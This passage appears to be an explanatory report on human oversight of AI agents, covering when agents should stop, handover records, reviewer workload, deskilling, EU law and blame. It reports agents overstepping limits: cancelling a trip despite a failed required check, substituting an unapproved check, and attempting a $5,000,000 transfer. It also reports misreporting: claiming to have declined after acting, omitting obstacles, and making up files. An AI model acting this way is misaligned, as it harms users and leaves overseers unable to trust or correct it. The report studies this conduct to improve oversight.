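In another task, the user told the agent not to cancel a trip unless a specific check of the traveller's identity succeeded, but the tool for that check was broken. Of seven models whose behaviour the paper describes, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried the tool five times, got five errors and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 confirmed the identity through a different tool, without permission to replace the check the user had required.

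Three models tried to send $5,000,000 from a personal bank account, and the transfer failed only because the account held $4,825.33. A test based only on whether money had moved would have counted these runs as safe.

If an agent reads a warning and continues, more warnings won't necessarily help. For conditions like the identity check, it is more dependable to have software block the cancellation until the check succeeds.

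### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, says they should limit side effects and ask when a misunderstanding could have serious consequences. In one example, a user asks the model to clean up a messy desktop, and the model should check before deleting files. In March 2026, OpenAI summarised its approach as having agents fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

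OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version asks models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. It also explains how earlier conversations and other context should inform a model's view of what the user wants. More context can let a model proceed without asking the user, but it can also make a wrong guess seem well founded.

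Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. If he is right, this matters for deciding when to stop, because the hard cases are those where both asking and going ahead have real downsides.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or making its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

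It also asks Claude to raise doubts before it starts, since a half-finished job can do more harm than one that is finished or never begun. It compares this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop in the middle. In one example from AgentAbstain, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left the traveller with no flight.

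Some doubts arise only once the work is under way, such as when a calendar conflicts with what the user said. An agent can find many of them early by doing all its reading and checking before it changes anything. If it still finds a problem partway through, it should first consider whether stopping there is safe. For example, if it has cancelled a customer's old refund but not yet sent the new one, it may be better to restore the old one before asking for help.

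The two companies' guidance is therefore similar on most points. Both companies want agents to settle small details themselves and to take more care over effects that are hard to reverse. But the AgentAbstain results show that their models don't reliably do this. In about one in ten runs where they should have stopped before changing something, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took the critical action and then told the user they had declined or needed clarification.

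### Reporting what blocked the work

An agent that gets stuck should report it, even if it still produced something. OpenAI's November 2026 launch page for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reports that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, but this protects only people who use the models with those instructions.

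Failing to report an obstacle can do more harm than the obstacle itself. Suppose the refund agent can't open a folder of scanned receipts and judges 40 claims from the customers' descriptions instead. If it reports this, the clerk can find the scans and check those claims. If it reports only that all 1,000 claims are finished, she has no reason to treat those 40 differently, and the office may learn of the problem from an audit months later.

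A useful report covers what the agent did, what it couldn't do and what it assumed. It should also mention any check the agent replaced with another, as Opus did with the traveller's identity. The software can supply part of this from its own log, which is safer than relying on the agent's summary. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes recording a deliberate abstention as a separate event type, so that nobody mistakes it for a crash, a timeout or silence.

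### When a user may be in danger

A person who tells a chatbot about plans for suicide may need help within minutes. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever instructions the business using the model has given it. That is the least a model should do, but the person still has to contact help themselves.

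In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sends ChatGPT conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. At that time it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. It said it was exploring letting adults name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could alert in severe cases. In September 2025, it began alerting parents who had linked their account to their teenager's when human reviewers saw signs that the teenager was in acute distress.

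The privacy objection is that people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, partly because they believe nobody is listening. If they learn that a stranger may read the conversation, some will stop talking about suicide but be no safer. An unexpected police visit can also frighten or endanger someone in crisis, and a parent who is alerted may be the person a teenager is afraid of.

False alarms make this objection stronger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught all 150 but also flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1,150 people, and about 1,000 of them would have shown no such signs. Calling the police automatically would therefore be a mistake. Human review removes many of the false alarms, but it requires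 reviewers to read the private conversations of people who were never at risk.

The reply to the privacy objection is that a company which knows someone may be about to die shouldn't ignore it, and can intervene without exposing everything the person wrote. It could tell a friend only that the person may need support. Letting users choose a contact in advance answers the objection best, because they have agreed to the alert and picked someone safe. This doesn't help people who never choose a contact, so the chatbot still has to encourage them to call a crisis line or someone they trust.

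The case for involving the police without the user's agreement is much stronger when the threat is to someone else, because that person can't consent and may not know about it. This assumes that a trained person has read the conversation and judged the danger to be imminent. In either case, the company should tell users beforehand when a person may read their conversations and whom it may contact.

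## Making human review work after a case is escalated

An agent in the refund office is handling an $800 claim for a returned laptop. The warehouse scanned the parcel when it arrived, but the courier recorded its weight as 0.4 kg, and the laptop weighs 2 kg. The agent can't approve that much money and can't explain the weight, so it pauses and escalates the claim to a supervisor. She has never seen the claim and is busy with another one. She needs a handover record like this:

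| The record should give | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision needed | Pay or refuse $800 for a returned laptop |
| The reason for stopping | Above the agent's limit, and the evidence conflicts |
| Evidence for paying | The warehouse scanned the parcel in on Monday |
| Evidence against | The courier's label shows 0.4 kg instead of 2 kg |
| What the agent has done | Emailed the customer to expect an answer by Thursday; paid nothing |
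| Options | Pay, refuse, ask the warehouse to open the parcel, or something else |
| Deadline and default | Thursday at 5 pm; if nobody answers, hold the payment and tell the customer |

A gap in the record can cause a new mistake. If the supervisor doesn't know about the email, for example, she might promise the customer a different date.

The record should also link to the courier's label and the warehouse scan, because the agent's summary may be wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite tests in which agents hid their failures by giving unsupported results or making up files. They recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log of its actions.

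### A proposed standard for handovers

Shahid and colleagues set out standard messages for this kind of work in their Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), a draft from June 2026. It is a proposal from one company, Brightbeam AI, and they say that it still needs trials in real organisations. One of their examples is also a refund:

1. A supervisor assigns the case to an agent, which looks up the order and drafts a reply offering a goodwill credit.
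2. The credit is above a policy limit, so the agent requests a review.
3. The reviewer edits the reply, changes the credit and records the reason.
4. The new credit is above a higher limit, so another reviewer has to agree.
5. A different agent issues the credit, and an auditor can later replay every step.

When a reviewer changes a draft, CHAP stores the original, the exact changes and the reason. An optional flag records whether the reviewer improved the decision's wording or replaced the decision with a different one. The office should work on how the agent writes if supervisors mostly soften its wording, and on the agent's judgment if they mostly change the amount.

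An agent can also ask a person a narrow question mid-task, with fixed answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, an HR chatbot asks whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. If nobody answers in time, it treats the request as needing individual consideration, so it neither promises nor refuses the leave.

At the end of a shift, a person can propose handing over open cases with notes on their status. The cases move only when somebody accepts them. In one sample note, the writer warns the next shift not to approve a draft that quotes yesterday's shipping policy.

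CHAP could make a review easier to carry out and audit, but Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a person from approving something without reading it, and that badly designed forms could encourage this. Even a complete log therefore doesn't prove that anyone thought about the case. Shahid and colleagues also haven't settled how to keep a permanent log while respecting people's right to have their data deleted.

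### Time to regain an understanding of the situation

The most thorough measurements of how long people need to take over from a machine come from cars that drive themselves but sometimes hand control back to the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

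In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took over from the automation in an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another 1,143 cases, reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly and a few take far longer, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for many drivers.

Drivers can start steering before they understand what is happening. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that drivers who had been looking elsewhere needed about seven seconds to regain awareness of the situation. Likewise, a supervisor can click "approve" before she understands a claim, so a fast response doesn't show that the handover worked.

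More time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time tend to overreact, and that results improve when they have somewhat more time than they need. But if a request to take over comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Similarly, a supervisor given five minutes to decide on a claim may guess, and one given three weeks may set it aside and have to relearn it.

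The office has to measure its own review times, since reading a file is very different from steering a car. Suppose eight of every ten escalated claims take four minutes to review and the other two, which are more difficult, take 20. The average is 7.2 minutes, but an eight-minute limit would cut short the review of every difficult claim.

Practice also seems to help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, an analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over faster if they had done so earlier in the experiment. They were also faster when the request came with a sound or vibration, and when they weren't holding a device. The office could have new supervisors practise on old escalated claims, and let them finish their current claim before showing them another.

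### A workload that leaves time to read

Suppose a supervisor has 300 minutes a day for escalated claims and needs three minutes to work out what each customer wants and what the agent has done.

| Escalated claims per day | Minutes per claim | Minutes left to weigh the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 |
| 60, with a better handover record | 5 | 4 |

Doubling the escalations halves the time per claim, but it cuts the time left to weigh the evidence by 71%. In the last row, a clear record lets her understand the claim in one minute instead of three, which doubles her time to weigh the evidence without extra staff.

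Claims also arrive unevenly, so a supervisor who is almost fully booked will often have a long queue. In a simple queueing model, where claims arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is:

average wait = (share of time busy ÷ share of time free) × average review time

With ten-minute reviews, customers wait an average of 40 minutes if the supervisor is busy 80% of the time, and 190 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. Keeping her busy nearly all the time therefore makes a tight deadline almost impossible to meet.

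Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine overloaded oversight, among other failures, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An office could easily cause it by adding agents one at a time. If ten agents each escalated six claims a day, the supervisor would have 60 to review, even though no single agent escalated many.

### A safe default if nobody answers

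A car that asks its driver to take over may start to slow down while it waits. An office also needs a default for claims that nobody reviews in time, and it should never treat silence as approval of an irreversible action.

The safest default is usually the one that is easiest to reverse, but it isn't always to do nothing. Holding a doubtful refund works because the office can still pay later. But if a benefits agency stops someone's payments while it waits for a reviewer, the person may miss a rent payment. It is probably safer to keep paying and recover any overpayment later.

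Whoever sets the policy should choose in advance the default outcome for claims the supervisor doesn't review by the deadline. If the agent chose the default for each claim, its own answer could take effect simply because the supervisor was busy. The office should also count how often supervisors miss the deadline. If 30% of escalated claims end in the default, too many are being decided without human review, and the office needs more reviewers or fewer escalations.

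### Independence and the power to overrule

A reviewer adds little if she only repeats the AI's reasoning, so she should write down a provisional answer before she sees the AI's recommendation. She still needs access to the whole file, because the AI chose which evidence to put in the record.

The reviewer's incentives matter too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the output, and that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. If the office pays supervisors a bonus for every claim they close, they lose money when they ask the warehouse to open a parcel.

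Agreeing with the AI can also feel safer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that experts who overrule an AI may have to defend their decision if it turns out to be wrong. The office can reduce this pressure by asking for an equally short reason whether the supervisor accepts or rejects the recommendation, because accepting is less work if only rejections require a reason.

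The reviewer also has to act before the consequences occur. Of the 63 public papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only six clearly described where a person or policy could stop the agent, and only four clearly described an independent check of its work.

In the laptop case, the supervisor looks at the courier's label and asks the warehouse to open the parcel. The laptop is inside, and the courier's scale was faulty. She approves the refund and records why. Before paying, the software checks that nobody else has refunded the order in the meantime. In her note, she also tells the office to recheck other claims it refused because of that courier's weights.

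### Loss of skill

Reviewers can correct an AI only if they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025). During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

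Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors detect polyps in late 2021, but used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives the results:

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
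| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, and the data are consistent with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The change in the number of adenomas found per examination wasn't statistically significant, and detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, didn't decline.

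The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Zhou notes that patients differed between the two periods, that the researchers may not have adjusted for every difference, and that they didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

Another explanation is workload. Venet Osmani, quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose their skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, such as by searching less actively. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

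A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
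|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' increase while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, using it would have been unlikely to weaken their skills.

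The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI, but it would be less reassuring for people who handle escalated cases. Like the Polish doctors, they keep using AI but have to do some of their work without it, in their case the hardest part.

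### How overseeing an AI may wear people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can follow, so the person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says.

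They add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired reviewer who approves a smooth but careless plan helps train the next model. That model could then learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make reviewers even less careful.

This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and don't show that it has happened in a deployed system. Much of their evidence on skills comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing an essay, rather than from people who supervised an agent. Their slogan is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. Still, approval fatigue and a lack of practice are reason enough to try the remedies, even if other parts of the argument are wrong.

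They group these remedies into six kinds, which the refund office could apply like this:

| Remedy | Example in the refund office |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Supervisors answer before they see the AI's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent groups related claims, and software checks the arithmetic |
| Monitoring of reviews | The office plants a few known errors and counts how many supervisors catch |
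| Training and exercises | Each clerk decides some claims every week without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Supervisors take breaks and rotate to other work |
| Role design | Supervisors know the subject and earn nothing extra for approving |

Developers would build most of the first three into the software, and the organisation using the agent would be responsible for the rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several together. Breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when a reviewer doesn't realise she is tired.

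Planted errors measure attention directly, but each supervisor sees too few of them for a precise estimate. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 in a month, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The office should therefore combine results from the whole team and use them to decide when people need a break or fewer claims. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance. The software would have to cancel any planted claim that a supervisor approved, so that no money went out.

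They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A person only has to judge a search result, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is still unfolding. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The Norwegian results are a reason not to assume every effect of working with AI is permanent.

### What EU law requires

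The EU's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that develop them to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output
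- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The requirements are stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

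These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). An ordinary shop's refund system probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case.

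Article 14 covers most of the conditions for useful review, but it sets no standard for how much time reviewers need or how many errors they should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection by itself, since physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. A company could therefore warn reviewers about automation bias and give them a stop button, but still leave them too little time to act on the warning or use the button.

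Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

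Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have struggled to find out how the score had led to the refusal,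 because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a human takes the last step. The Court gave no percentage for how closely the human must follow the score for Article 22 to apply, and a high acceptance rate can't settle the question. An organisation would have better evidence if it could show that reviewers regularly open the file and sometimes change the outcome.

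### Who answers for a failed review

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and found that they generally rely on people to make corrections that, according to the evidence, people can't make. The policies can also legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer its critics by saying that a person has the final say.

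Michigan's false fraud accusations suggest that human review can leave many of a system's errors uncorrected. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, a 2018 article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that fraud findings were wrong 44% of the time even when staff had some part in them. The computer was wrong much more often on its own, but a system that falsely accuses people so often shouldn't be in use, with or without human review.

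The reviewer may also take the blame when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person closest to an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. That person absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, but public discussion of those errors could easily obscure how the automation and their training had left them unprepared.

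There are still good reasons to keep a person responsible. A customer can tell a supervisor about something no form covers, and a supervisor can see when a rule produces an absurd result. People also check more carefully when they have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, as the students did in the flight-simulator experiment.

Green wants to move the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions, rather than leave decisions to algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want developers and employers to share the work of oversight, most of which now falls on users.

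These proposals are compatible with holding individuals responsible, but only for what they can control. A supervisor who has ten minutes, the full file and the power to refuse should answer for approving a claim without reading it. If she has only two minutes and a bonus for speed, the managers who set up her job should answer for most of the errors she misses.

The refund office could apply Green's test to its own supervisors before it relies on their reviews. It could have them decide 200 doubtful claims under normal working conditions and ask an independent panel to establish the right answers. If the AI is right on 160 claims and the supervisors on 162, the reviews have barely improved accuracy, and the office shouldn't cite them as a reason to trust the system.
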